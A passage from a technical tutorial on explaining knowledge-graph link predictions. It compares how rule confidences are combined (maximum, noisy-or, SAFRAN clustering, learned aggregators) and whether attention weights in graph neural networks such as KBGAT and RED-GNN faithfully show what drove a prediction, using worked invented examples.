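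A rule with a dangling variable can hide the same problem. The tutorial also has the rule speaks(X, english) ← lives(X, A), with a confidence of 0.62. If Anna lives in Germany, the explanation for predicting that she speaks English would be lives(anna, germany). The rule would apply equally well if she lived anywhere else, and its confidence is practically the same as with no facts at all, so the explanation is less specific than it looks.

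AnyBURL's current version gives both kinds of rule much less influence, multiplying the confidence of empty-body rules by 0.01 and that of rules with a dangling variable by 0.1. The developers say this was partly unintended, because they had tried out the weights and forgotten to remove them. An explanation that gave the second rule's confidence as 0.62 would therefore misstate the number the model used, 0.062.

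Rules about particular entities can be hard to judge. For the physicist Michael Fisher, the two rules that best supported King's College as an employer were these, each with a confidence of about 0.08:

- employer(X, Y) ← studiedAt(X, Y)
- employer(X, kingscoll) ← employer(X, leiden)

Readers can easily see why people might work where they studied. The other rule links two universities without indicating what connects them, so a reader can't tell whether there is a real connection or a few careers happened to coincide. Rules that name particular entities can still make sense, though. Betz also found a rule, with a confidence of 0.86, that cheese contains whatever nutrients milk contains. This makes sense to readers who already know that cheese is made from milk, which the rule doesn't state.

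A single rule can also have many groundings. Confidence counts only distinct predictions, so isoetarine's three groundings count no more than one would, even though a reader may reasonably think that three similar drugs make a stronger case. When Betz's method needs a single explanation and the best rule has several groundings, it picks one at random. If it picks the salbutamol triples, they might appear essential, although the rule would still predict asthma without them.

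A general rule and a specific one can give the same case different confidences. In an invented example, one rule predicts with confidence 0.8 that people speak the official language of their country, and another predicts with confidence 0.15 that residents of Ireland speak Irish. For Seán, who lives in Ireland, both rules predict speaks(seán, irish). Both confidences can be correct because the first is calculated from residents of all countries and the second only from residents of Ireland. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. The Irish figure is clearly more relevant to Seán, but an explanation that showed only the most confident rule would give 0.8. In other cases, the specific rule may be less reliable because it rests on very few predictions.

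Two rules can make one piece of evidence look like two if they rely on the same fact. Betz and colleagues mention a rule that people like their friends and another that Lisa's friends like Lisa. If Bernd is Lisa's friend, both rules predict that he likes her from the same triple, friends(bernd, lisa). Such overlaps are common in large rule sets. *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025) argues that large rule sets make predictions harder to explain. A complete trace may be too long to read, and shortening it may remove the rules that matter most to the score.

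## How several rules are combined into one score

Three rules predict worksFor(anna, google): the internship rule with a confidence of 0.64, the shared-city rule with 0.44 and the cooperation rule with 0.41. The model ranks google against other possible employers by a single score, which an aggregation function computes from these confidences. Hundreds of rules can predict the same triple. The choice of function affects the ranking and determines which rules a user has to see to understand a score.

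Adding the confidences works badly because rules overlap to very different degrees. Betz and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of rules. The first pair predicts that a person speaks English, with one rule based on living in London (confidence 0.82) and the other on living in the UK (0.81). The second pair predicts that a person plays for Germany, with one rule based on being a footballer at Bayern Munich (0.30) and the other on being born in Germany (0.05).

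Everyone who lives in London lives in the UK, so for a Londoner the UK rule adds almost nothing. Bayern Munich has players from many countries, so a player's German birth is additional evidence that he plays for Germany. A good score would therefore rise clearly in the football case but hardly at all in the London case. The four confidences don't show which pair of rules overlaps, so a function that uses only confidences has to be based on a general assumption about overlap.

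### The strongest rule or all of them

Maximum aggregation uses only the highest confidence, so Anna's score is 0.64. Lisa, who was never an intern at Google, gets 0.44 from the shared-city rule.

This leaves many ties because one rule often predicts several candidates. Suppose Anna lives in Switzerland and the graph lists German, French and Italian as its languages. The rule that people speak the language of their country then gives all three the same score. AnyBURL breaks such ties by comparing the candidates' second-highest confidences, then their third-highest, and so on until it finds a difference. This lexicographic method, known as Max+, ranks the candidates but doesn't give them new scores. A candidate with one rule at 0.8 still ranks above a candidate with hundreds of rules at 0.6.

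Noisy-or aggregation uses every predicting rule. It multiplies together each rule's chance of being wrong and subtracts the product from 1:

- Anna: 1 − (0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59) ≈ 0.88
- Lisa: 1 − (0.56 × 0.59) ≈ 0.67

The formula comes from Bayesian networks, where it describes several independent causes of one effect. Each additional rule raises the score, even a weak one. A hundred rules, each with a confidence of 0.05, give a score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

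Betz and colleagues' 2023 paper on aggregation proposed a compromise called top-h noisy-or, which applies the same formula to only the h strongest rules. With h = 2, Anna's score is 1 − (0.36 × 0.56) ≈ 0.80, while Lisa's stays at 0.67 because she has only two rules. With h = 1, the result is the maximum. Developers can choose h separately for each relation and for head and tail queries. Betz recommends h = 5 as the new default in place of Max+, partly because it produces an actual score, which is useful for deciding whether to accept a single triple.

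These functions can rank the same candidates differently. Ott, Meilicke and Samwald (2021), in *SAFRAN*, which presents a program for applying learned rules, give an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate | Confidences of its rules | Maximum | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| b | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| c | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Max+ ranks b first, then a, then c. Noisy-or ranks c first because c has two good rules, while a and b each have one very good rule and one poor one.

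### What the functions assume

Betz and colleagues showed that the maximum and noisy-or calculate the same probability under different assumptions. Researchers had long regarded the maximum as a computational shortcut with no probabilistic meaning.

They start by interpreting a rule's confidence as the probability that the rule is true. If a rule is true, all its predictions are true. A triple therefore counts as true if at least one of the rules that predict it is true, and its score is the probability of that. Rules that don't predict the triple don't affect its score.

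The confidences determine how likely each rule is to be true, but not how often rules are true together. For the internship rule (0.64) and the shared-city rule (0.44), two possible assumptions give these probabilities:

| Which rules are true | Independent rules | Maximally correlated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Only the internship rule | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Only the shared-city rule | 0.16 | 0 |
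| Neither | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| At least one | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In both columns, the internship rule is true with probability 0.64 and the shared-city rule with probability 0.44, which matches their confidences. If the rules are independent, both are false with probability 0.36 × 0.56 ≈ 0.20. Subtracting this from 1 gives the noisy-or score.

Maximal correlation means that the two rules are true together as often as their confidences allow. For two rules with confidences p and q, where p is the larger, the highest possible correlation is:

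- √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

This gives about 0.66 for the internship and shared-city rules. It would be 1 only if their confidences were equal. At the 0.66 limit, the shared-city rule is true only when the internship rule is also true, so it adds nothing to the score. The probability that at least one rule is true is then 0.64, the maximum of the two confidences.

The same holds for any number of rules. With all three of Anna's rules at maximal correlation, only four situations are possible. All three rules are true with probability 0.41, only the internship and shared-city rules with 0.03, only the internship rule with 0.20, and none with 0.36. The first three probabilities again add up to 0.64.

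Neither assumption is realistic for large sets of learned rules. According to Betz, the maximum tends to be too low, often with scores such as 0.02, and noisy-or too high. With many rules, noisy-or scores can come so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so the candidates can't be ranked. The maximum is the lowest probability that the confidences permit. The true probability can be higher than noisy-or if the rules tend to be true in different cases. The chance that at least one of Anna's two strongest rules is true could then be as high as 1. Top-h noisy-or lies between the maximum and full noisy-or, but what it assumes about the dependence between rules is still an open question.

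The derivation also takes the rules' confidences as given. If gaps in the graph have made a rule's confidence too low, the right assumption about dependence between rules will not correct it.

### Reasoning with chains of rules

Betz and colleagues test whether a system that reasons about London and the UK accounts for the overlap between them. They use ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical rules and can chain them. Their program contains the two rules about speaking English, with confidences of 0.82 for London and 0.81 for the UK, and a third rule, with a confidence of 0.79, which predicts that people who live in London live in the UK.

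This third rule is always right in reality, but its confidence is below 1 because some Londoners in the graph have no link showing that they live in the UK.

Suppose the graph contains only lives(marta, london). The London rule is the only one that predicts speaks(marta, english) directly, so the maximum and noisy-or are both 0.82. ProbLog considers all eight combinations of true and false rules and adds up the probabilities of those from which the triple follows. The triple follows in the four combinations where the London rule is true, which have a total probability of 0.82. It also follows if the London rule is false but the other two are true, because Marta then lives in the UK and UK residents speak English:

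- direct route: 0.82
- only the route through the UK: 0.18 × 0.81 × 0.79 ≈ 0.115
- ProbLog's score: 0.82 + 0.115 ≈ 0.935

The extra 0.115 is hard to justify because it comes from inferring that a Londoner lives in the UK, which adds no new evidence about the languages she speaks. If the graph also contains lives(marta, uk), noisy-or and ProbLog both give 1 − (0.18 × 0.19) ≈ 0.966, while the maximum stays at 0.82. The rule connecting London to the UK then has no effect because its conclusion is already in the graph.

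Betz and colleagues proved that ProbLog's score is never below the noisy-or score for the same rules, so where noisy-or is too high, ProbLog is at least as far off. Betz thinks chaining, which applies rules to the predictions of other rules, is useful for small problems with hand-written rules. With millions of learned rules, some rule usually makes the right prediction directly, and the hard part is giving that prediction a sensible score. When Betz added rule predictions to FB15k-237 and applied the rules again, the rankings got worse.

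Markov logic, another method of combining logic with probability, has a different problem. When rules aren't chained, it gives each rule a weight, adds the weights and converts the sum into a probability. One natural choice of weight for a rule with confidence c is the logarithm of its odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), because a single rule then gets a score equal to its confidence. For Anna, the weights are about 0.58, −0.24 and −0.36. They add up to −0.03, which corresponds to a score of 0.49, lower than the first rule would give alone.

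The shared-city and cooperation rules lowered Anna's score from 0.64 because any confidence below 0.5 counts as evidence against the triple. In Betz's example, ten rules, each with a confidence of 0.4, produce a score of 0.02. That makes little sense in link prediction, where most candidates are wrong and a rule that is right 40% of the time is strong evidence. Markov logic can also learn better weights from data, but it would need far too many variables for graphs of this size.

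### When rules repeat each other

Noisy-or is less useful because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. In an example from Betz, one rule predicts that experts in a field work for companies in that field, and another predicts the same for graduates. Suppose the graph lists the same people as experts and as graduates, and half of the predictions are right. Both rules then make identical predictions, each with a confidence of 0.5. Noisy-or gives these predictions a score of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, although half of them are still wrong.

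Learned rule sets are full of such repetition. Ott and colleagues list three rules about John, who lives in the UK:

- 0.9: speaks(X, Y) ← lives(X, A), lang(A, Y)
- 0.7: speaks(john, Y) ← lives(john, A), lang(A, Y)
- 0.6: speaks(X, english) ← lives(X, A), lang(A, english)

All three rules predict that John speaks English from the same two triples, lives(john, uk) and lang(uk, english), but noisy-or still raises the score to 0.988. Other redundant rules are harder to detect. For example, a rule about someone's uncle may duplicate one about a parent's brother, and a rule about a country's capital overlaps with one about its cities. A program can't rely on the graph to find these overlaps, because the graph may not include these connections or enough data to infer them.

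Deleting rules isn't a good solution either. Betz considers a general rule that people are friends with whoever they like, which has a confidence of 0.57, and a more specific rule about people who like Lisa, which has a confidence of 0.78. Noisy-or combines these confidences into 0.905. Deleting the general rule would remove the model's predictions about everyone else, and deleting the specific one would make its estimate for Lisa less precise.

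A specific rule can be a reason to doubt a prediction. In Seán's case, the general rule about official languages has a confidence of 0.8, while the rule about residents of Ireland has a confidence of only 0.15. The second rule's low confidence should reduce confidence in speaks(seán, irish), but noisy-or raises the score from 0.8 to 0.83.

SAFRAN groups overlapping rules before combining them. For each pair of rules with the same head relation, it estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of predictions the rules share divided by the number of distinct predictions they make together. If one rule makes 100 predictions, another makes 80, and they share 60, the index is 60/120 = 0.5. Rules whose index exceeds a threshold go into the same cluster. SAFRAN then takes the maximum within each cluster and applies noisy-or to these maxima.

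For John, putting all three rules in one cluster would give a score of 0.9 instead of 0.988. For Anna, it might make sense to group the shared-city and cooperation rules, since companies often cooperate with nearby universities. That cluster would score 0.44, and combining it with the internship rule would give 0.80.

The right threshold depends on the rules. If a specific rule makes 50 predictions and a general rule makes the same 50 among 5,000, their index is only 0.01, even though the specific rule predicts nothing that the general rule doesn't. SAFRAN therefore chooses the thresholds that give the best rankings on a validation set. It does this separately for each relation and query direction, and in its more thorough version also for each combination of rule types. The method is equivalent to maximum aggregation when all the rules for a relation form one cluster, and to noisy-or when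 every rule has its own cluster.

Ott and colleagues illustrate the effect with a query for the singer Bryan Adams's genre. Maximum aggregation ranks heavy metal first and the correct answer, pop rock, third. SAFRAN ranks pop rock first by combining evidence from different clusters. They argue that maximum aggregation gives a single rule too much influence here, and that clusters also make better explanations if they group similar reasons.

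That condition may not hold. Two rules based on different evidence can make the same predictions because both are reliable, and SAFRAN would treat their agreement as repetition. The clusters can also be too large for a reader to understand as one reason. For the relation isAffiliatedTo in YAGO3-10, one cluster contained 787,452 of the 884,196 rules. For predictions that depend mainly on this cluster, the method is practically the same as maximum aggregation. Ott and colleagues left a closer study of the clusters' quality to later work.

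### Learning how to combine rules

The overlap between rules can also be learned from examples. Betz applies the rules to the training graph and records which rules predict each triple. Predicted triples in the graph become positive examples, and the rest become negative examples. Some of the negatives will be true facts missing from the graph, so the training data has the same weakness as the rule confidences.

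One method keeps the noisy-or formula but replaces each confidence with a learned number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers so that positive examples get high scores and negative ones low scores. Suppose the two rules about experts and graduates both make one right prediction and one wrong one. The standard training penalty totals about 1.67 if the noisy-or score is 0.75 and 1.39, the lowest possible, if it is 0.5. Training therefore moves the score toward 0.5, which removes the double counting.

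The combined score doesn't determine how much each rule matters. The score is 0.5 if the learned confidences are 0.5 for the expert rule and 0 for the graduate rule, if they are 0 and 0.5, or if both are about 0.29. An explanation based on these confidences could therefore attribute the prediction entirely to expertise, entirely to graduation, or equally to both. A learned confidence of 0 doesn't mean that a rule is usually wrong, since the graduate rule is right half the time whatever confidence it is given.

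Another method, logistic regression, gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that predict a candidate. Noisy-or is similar, because it ranks candidates in the same order as the sum of −ln(1 − c) over the confidences c of their rules. For Anna, the three terms are 1.02, 0.58 and 0.53, which add up to 2.13, so the noisy-or score is 1 − e^(−2.13) ≈ 0.88. Logistic regression learns the weights instead of calculating them from the confidences, adds a constant for each relation and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

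The weights can be negative, which allows the model to handle cases like Seán's. Suppose the constant is 0, the rule about official languages has a weight of 1.39, and the rule about Ireland has a weight of −3.12. If only the rule about official languages applies to someone, the score is 0.8. For Seán, both rules apply and the total is −1.73, which gives a score of 0.15. The rule about Ireland still predicts that he speaks Irish, but it lowers the score for that prediction. An explanation that lists this rule as a supporting reason gets the direction of its effect wrong.

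Betz also tested a version that squares the weights so that none can be negative. This version ranked answers at least as well on three benchmarks, so good rankings did not require letting rules count against a prediction. Its explanations are easier to read because every rule listed supports the prediction. But it could not reproduce the correction for Seán, because adding the Irish rule could never lower the score.

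A more elaborate method represents each rule by a vector, as embedding models do for entities. In what Betz calls the sparse aggregator, the vector divides a rule's confidence among a fixed number of positions, 40 or 50 in the experiments. For each position, the model takes the largest value from any predicting rule, and it combines these values with noisy-or. An invented example with two positions shows how this can deal with overlap:

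| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internship | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Shared city | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Cooperation | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Largest value | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The score is 1 − (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.76. The cooperation rule has no effect because most of its confidence is in the same position as that of the shared-city rule, which is slightly stronger. A score can never depend on more rules than there are positions, and a reader can still see which rules affected it.

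The dense aggregator lacks this property. It passes the vectors of all predicting rules through a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Betz sorts the rules by confidence, and each of the network's four layers updates every rule's vector with information from the rules above it. Each layer has four sets of attention weights, which control how much each of those rules contributes. The model then averages the vectors and computes a score from the result.

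A user can still list every rule that predicts a triple, with its groundings. But Betz writes that attention makes it almost impossible to trace what each rule contributed to the score. The same rule can have different effects depending on which others apply. Betz also found that certain random combinations of rules produced strongly negative scores, but could not determine whether the model had learned any particular pattern from them. A developer could show the attention weights as an explanation, but would then need to check whether they really reflect the rules' influence, so a model can raise the same doubts as a neural one even when all its predictions come from readable rules.

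### How much of the list to show

The aggregation function determines how much information a complete explanation of a score needs:

| Method | What the explanation must list |
|---|---|
| Maximum | The strongest rule and its confidence |
| Max+ | The rules in order of confidence, down to the first difference from the rival candidate |
| Noisy-or | Every predicting rule and its confidence |
| Top-h noisy-or | The h strongest rules and their confidences |
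| SAFRAN | Every cluster that contains a predicting rule, with the strongest such rule in each |
| Learned noisy-or | Every predicting rule and its learned confidence |
| Logistic regression | The relation's constant and every predicting rule's weight, including its sign |
| Sparse aggregator | The rules with the largest value in some position, and those values |
| Dense aggregator | Every predicting rule and the whole network, with no separate figure for each rule |

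When the list of rules is long, an explanation can show only the strongest one. This fully explains the score under maximum aggregation, but not under noisy-or. With noisy-or, Anna's internship rule accounts for 1.02 of the total of 2.13, or 48%, so showing it alone would leave out more than half of the support. For a triple with a hundred rules at 0.05 each, the user would see a confidence of 0.05 next to a noisy-or score of 0.994.

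When an explanation shows only the strongest rule for each candidate, it can be hard to see why one candidate ranks above another. In the example with candidates a, b and c, noisy-or ranks c first, but a user would see a score of 0.8 for c and 0.9 for the other two. Under Max+, two candidates may share the same strongest rule, as with the Swiss languages, and their order then depends on a weaker rule that the explanation leaves out.

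Chance can also affect which rule comes out strongest. The rules about Michael Fisher's studies and his job at Leiden supported King's College with nearly equal confidence. Because AnyBURL estimates confidences from samples, running it again could reverse their order. The user would then get a different reason for almost the same score.

Showing more rules doesn't always help. If the model uses top-5 noisy-or, five rules explain the score completely, but they may all rest on the same fact. The three rules about John would look like three reasons to believe that he speaks English, when the only evidence is that he lives in the UK and that English is spoken there. Listing the triples behind each rule would make the repetition obvious here, but it would be harder to notice if one rule used his uncle and another his father's brother, because the triples would look different even though they described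 the same relative.

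## How attention weights are computed and shown as explanations

A graph neural network that predicts worksFor(anna, google) may assign attention weights to the triples around anna, such as 0.69 to her internship and 0.31 to her studies. These weights can be shown as an explanation in place of rules, which the network does not have. The network uses the weights to compute its score, so no separate program has to estimate them afterwards.

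A basic graph neural network averages over an entity's neighbours, giving each the same weight. The graph attention network, or GAT, instead takes a weighted average and learns the weights, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) explain in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* But GAT doesn't use the types of relations, so it would treat an internship at Google and a lawsuit against Google alike. Nathani, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) added relations to the calculation in *Learning Attention-based Embeddings for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, and their model is now usually known as KBGAT.

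### Weighting Anna's triples

KBGAT takes its starting vectors from TransE, a simple embedding model in which the vectors of a subject and a relation should add up to the vector of the object. It then computes a new vector for each entity from the triples around it. For anna, it goes through four steps:

1. Triple vector: c = W₁[anna ; google ; internAt]
2. Raw score: b = LeakyReLU(W₂c)
3. Attention weight: α = eᵇ / (the sum of eᵇ over all of anna's triples)
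4. New vector: anna′ = σ(the sum of α × c over all of anna's triples)

The brackets join three vectors end to end, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the model learns. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The third step, softmax, turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the last step, the model applies another simple function, σ, to each number.

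Here is an invented case with vectors of two numbers each, in which W₂ simply adds the two numbers:

| Triple | Triple vector c | Raw score b | eᵇ | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internAt(anna, google) | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.69 |
| studentAt(anna, uni) | (2.0, −1.6) | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.31 |

(In KBGAT, entities collect information from triples that point to them, while both of these point away from anna. The example therefore assumes that the graph also contains each triple in reverse, which is a common arrangement.)

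The weighted sum is (1.24, −0.29). The internship has more than twice the weight of the studies, but each triple contributes 0.62 to the first number. The internship contributes 0.21 to the second number, and the studies contribute −0.50. The studies contribute this much despite their lower weight because their triple vector is larger. An attention weight is the factor by which the model multiplies a triple's vector, so it doesn't give the size or direction of the triple's contribution.

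The weights also depend on how many triples an entity has. If the graph gained the triple speaks(anna, english) with a raw score of 0.4, the internship's weight would fall from 0.69 to 0.53, even though its raw score stayed the same. If an entity has only one triple, that triple's weight is always 1, however low its raw score. Such entities are common in sparse graphs. Nathani and colleagues report a median of one incoming triple per entity in WN18RR, compared with eight in FB15k-237.

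KBGAT repeats the calculation in several attention heads, each with its own W₁ and W₂. Each head produces its own weights, so one might give more weight to the internship and another to the studies. The network's first layer joins the heads' results end to end, and the last layer averages them.

Stacking layers adds information from more distant triples to an entity's vector. After the first layer, the vector for uni contains information about the city, and the second layer passes some of it on to anna. KBGAT also adds shortcuts between entities that are several steps apart. The relation vector for a shortcut from anna to city is the sum of the vectors for studentAt and locatedIn. The model can give such a shortcut a high weight, but a user would not find it as a triple in the graph.

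### From Anna's vector to a score

KBGAT turns the vectors from these steps into a score for worksFor(anna, google). It first adds transformed copies of the starting vectors for anna and google to their new ones, so that the original information isn't lost. A separate decoder network, ConvKB, then lines up the vectors for anna, worksFor and google. At each position, small filters combine the three numbers, and a weighted sum of the results gives the score.

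Nathani and colleagues train the attention layers first, then the decoder. The attention layers learn to make the vectors of a subject and a relation add up to that of the object, as in TransE. The decoder then learns to score triples. The attention weights therefore come from training for a task related to the decoder's.

Anna's weights of 0.69 and 0.31 cover only part of this computation. They leave out the decoder and the copy of her starting vector that bypasses the attention layers. They also leave out how the model built google's vector, using separate weights on triples such as cooperatesWith(uni, google).

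Some models adjust the weights further. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Global Information in Local Attention for Knowledge Representation Learning*, multiply each attention weight by a measure of how important the neighbour is in the whole graph. They reason that a superstar in the cast of *Titanic* is more informative about the film than the other actors. Suppose this measure is 0.3 for google and 0.7 for uni. The full weight is then 0.69 × 0.3 ≈ 0.21 for the internship and 0.31 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22 for the studies. Showing only the attention weights would therefore rank the two triples in the wrong order.

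### Weights that ignore the question

KBGAT's four steps don't use the queried relation, worksFor, so Anna's internship has the same weight whether the query is worksFor(anna, ?) or speaks(anna, ?). Her weights are also the same for every candidate answer, so an explanation of worksFor(anna, siemens) would highlight her internship at Google just as strongly.

Brody and colleagues proved that a GAT layer with one head ranks neighbours in the same order for every entity. Before LeakyReLU is applied, the score is the sum of one part from the entity and one from its neighbour. The entity's part is the same for all its neighbours, so it cannot change their order. The same argument applies to KBGAT, which also multiplies by two matrices in succession and applies LeakyReLU only at the end.

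Suppose Carla also interned at Google and studied at Anna's university, but her own part of the sum is 2 lower than Anna's. Her sums are −0.8 for the internship and −1.6 for the university. If LeakyReLU divides negative numbers by 5, the raw scores become −0.16 and −0.32, and the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. These weights are closer together than Anna's, but the internship still has the larger one, as it would for anyone with both triples. The order can differ between heads.

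Brody and colleagues solve this problem in GATv2 by applying LeakyReLU between the two multiplications. They tested GAT and GATv2 on a puzzle in which the model has to find the value that belongs to the letter at each point of a graph. GAT with one head couldn't learn even the training examples, while GATv2 solved the puzzle perfectly. In GATv2, the order of the weights can depend on the entity, but still not on the queried relation.

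### Weights that depend on the question

RED-GNN includes the queried relation when it computes attention weights. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Relational Digraph* (Zhang and Yao, 2021) gives the example of a person, Sam, and a Spider-Man film. The same triples connect Sam to the film whether the query asks if he starred in it or if he directed it, but different triples are relevant to each query.

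For worksFor(anna, ?), RED-GNN starts at anna and moves outward one triple per layer. The first layer reaches google through the internship, the second through the university's cooperation with Google, and the third through the shared city. After three layers, the vector for google combines all three routes. The model multiplies each number in this vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score, so there is no separately trained decoder. An entity that no route reaches scores 0.

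The weight of a triple depends on the vector that has reached its starting point, the triple's own relation and the queried relation:

- α = sigmoid(w · ReLU(W[vector so far ; internAt ; worksFor]))

Here w and W are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The sigmoid separately turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1, so the weights needn't add up to 1. Raw scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would give weights of 0.77 and 0.60, and adding a third triple would not change them. Zhang and Yao chose this function so that the model could select several triples around the same entity.

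The model ranked answers less well when Zhang and Yao removed the queried relation from the attention weights and used it only in the final scoring step. The MRR fell from 0.37 to 0.27 on a version of FB15k-237 and from 0.70 to 0.66 on a version of WN18RR. This shows that the weights matter to the model's accuracy, but not that a person can read them as reasons.

Zhang and Yao also argue mathematically that the weights are interpretable. They prove that, for any set of rules whose bodies form paths, RED-GNN has parameter values at which the triples with attention weights above a threshold are exactly those that the rules use. But the proof doesn't show that training will find these values. Zhang and Yao describe the weights of an earlier model, GraIL, as uninterpretable, although those weights also depend on the queried relation.

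A more recent model, *GraphOracle* (2025), also applies attention to a graph whose points are relations instead of entities. A weight in this graph might measure how much internAt influences the vector for another relation when the query is about worksFor. Such a weight is closer to a general pattern than a weight on Anna's internship, but it doesn't identify any stored fact about her.

### Turning weights into an explanation

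The simplest way to show attention weights as an explanation is to print each one next to its triple. Hoang-Minh (2025), in *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, illustrates KBGAT with a diagram that labels each link around the United States with its weight. For RED-GNN, Zhang and Yao show only the triples that lie on routes between the two entities and have weights of at least 0.5. The weights are the same for every candidate answer, but each candidate has its own routes and therefore its own diagram.

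One of their pictures explains why the model predicted that a person was someone's son in a graph of family relationships. The graph records the son's uncle, and the predicted father is that uncle's only brother. The picture can show this branching evidence, which a single path through the graph could not. It doesn't state that the father is the only brother, so the reader has to notice that there are no others.

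A model with several heads and layers computes several weights for each triple, up to four with two heads and two layers. A developer who wants one number per triple has to combine them. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who use attention to explain graph networks mostly take the average. If one head gives Anna's internship a weight of 0.69 and another gives it 0.21, the average is 0.45, which the model never uses.

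Averaging over layers also ignores where a triple comes in the computation. Shin and colleagues instead follow every route from a triple to the entity whose vector they want to explain. They multiply the weights along each route and add up the products. In their example, a link has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. What it passes on in the first layer reaches the final vector only after the second layer has multiplied it by another 0.25:

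- route through the second layer only: 0.25
- route through both layers: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- total: 0.475

The average would be 0.575. The difference can be larger for distant triples. Suppose locatedIn(uni, city) has a weight of 0.9 at uni in both layers, and the triple about anna's studies has a weight of 0.31 at anna in the second layer. For the city triple, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.9 × 0.31 ≈ 0.28, because its information reaches anna's vector only through the triple about her studies.

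Shin and colleagues developed the method for classifying the points of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, not for link prediction. Applied to KBGAT, it would summarise how triples contribute to anna's vector but would still leave out the decoder. It also multiplies only the weights, while the actual contributions depend on the triple vectors too. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these numbers matches a triple's real influence.

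### From weighted triples to rules

*Knowledge Graph Embedding in E-commerce Applications* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an online retailer's knowledge graph of more than 70 billion triples about products, shops and customers. Staff check predicted triples before adding them, and they also want reusable rules. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, built an attention model to provide both explanations and rules. They tested it on part of the graph with 72,849 entities.

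To predict worksFor(anna, google), this model would estimate anna's vector from each triple around her and also from the prediction itself, as google's vector minus that of worksFor. The closer a neighbouring triple's estimate is to the prediction's, the more weight the triple gets. The weights therefore depend on both the queried relation and the candidate answer. The model then combines the neighbours' estimates using these weights and checks, as TransE would, whether the result plus the worksFor vector is close to google's vector.

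Each explanation is one triple or a chain of triples. Its score is the product of the weights along the chain, multiplied by a fixed number for that length of chain. The program shows the explanations with the highest scores and turns them into rules by replacing the entities that triples share with variables. For instance, it explains the prediction that an item of clothing suits middle-aged people by its crew neck, which gives this rule:

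- suitableFor(X, middleAge) ← collarStyle(X, crewNeck)

Zhang and colleagues keep a rule if at least five explanations lead to it. They count it as high quality if its head coverage is above 0.7 and it has at least 20 correct predictions. Of the model's 9,560 rules, 2,004 (21%) were high quality, though the paper gives the share as 31%. Those rules produced 163,452 new triples, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many were true. AMIE found no high-quality rules, because this graph has few rules of the kind it looks for.

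Head coverage is a poor test of such rules because it doesn't count wrong predictions. One of the generated rules classifies a product as a glass if its listed number is 1. If most glasses are sold singly, the rule has high head coverage, even though most products sold singly are not glasses. Its confidence would reveal this. The attention weight cannot, because it only measures how strongly the model drew on that triple for one product. The model also doesn't use the rules for its predictions, so deleting a bad rule would change nothing. (Other neural models learn weights for relations from which a program can decode rules more directly.)

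Zhang and colleagues also asked experts from the business to check predicted triples, with and without explanations:

| Explanations shown | Precision | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 862.5 |
| From TransE | 64.3% | 787.3 |
| From the attention model | 69.7% | 491.0 |

The experts needed 43% less time with the attention model's explanations, and their precision hardly changed. This is a considerable practical benefit, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts or of the triples they checked. As with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, a benefit to users doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

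Attention weights can be computed even for a model that doesn't use them, such as TransE, which scores a triple from three vectors without using neighbouring triples. Zhang and colleagues put TransE's trained vectors into their attention formula and got weights, explanations and rules in the same format as for the model that did use attention. For both models, over 95% of the test triples had at least one explanation that Zhang and colleagues counted as valid, meaning that the graph contained a similar case. A reader could not tell from the format that only one model had used the weights.

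### Two explanations of Anna's job

The table compares two explanations of worksFor(anna, google), one from the internship rule, which has a confidence of 0.64, and one from KBGAT's attention weights in the invented case above.

| | Rule | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | A general pattern and the stored triples that match it | Single triples around anna |
| Meaning of the number | 64% of the rule's distinct predictions are already in the graph | The internship has 69% of the total weight in one head of one layer |
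| Scope beyond this case | The same rule and confidence apply to every intern | The weights apply to anna only, but to every question about her |
| Checking against the graph | A reader can look up the internship and recount the confidence | A reader can look up the internship but needs the trained model to compute 0.69 |
| What is left out | Other rules that predict the triple, and the reason why the pattern holds | The triple vectors, anna's starting vector, google's vector and the decoder |

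The two numbers are similar but unrelated. Under maximum aggregation, 0.64 is also the score of Anna's triple, but an attention weight of 0.69 can occur with any score, even one that ranks google last.

Unlike an attention weight, a rule has a list of cases it applies to, so a reader can also look at its exceptions. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives an AnyBURL rule that drugs associated with tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) are also associated with hypotension (low blood pressure). The rule has 88 exceptions among 238 cases.

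Some entries in the table would be different for RED-GNN. Its weights depend on worksFor, and it has no separate decoder or starting vectors for entities. Its explanation can also show whole routes from anna to google. But attention weights still don't give a general statement that a reader could dispute. The reader has to infer the pattern and may infer one that the model doesn't use. For example, someone who sees internAt(anna, google) highlighted will probably assume that the model has learned that interns often get hired.

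## Whether attention weights show what drove a prediction

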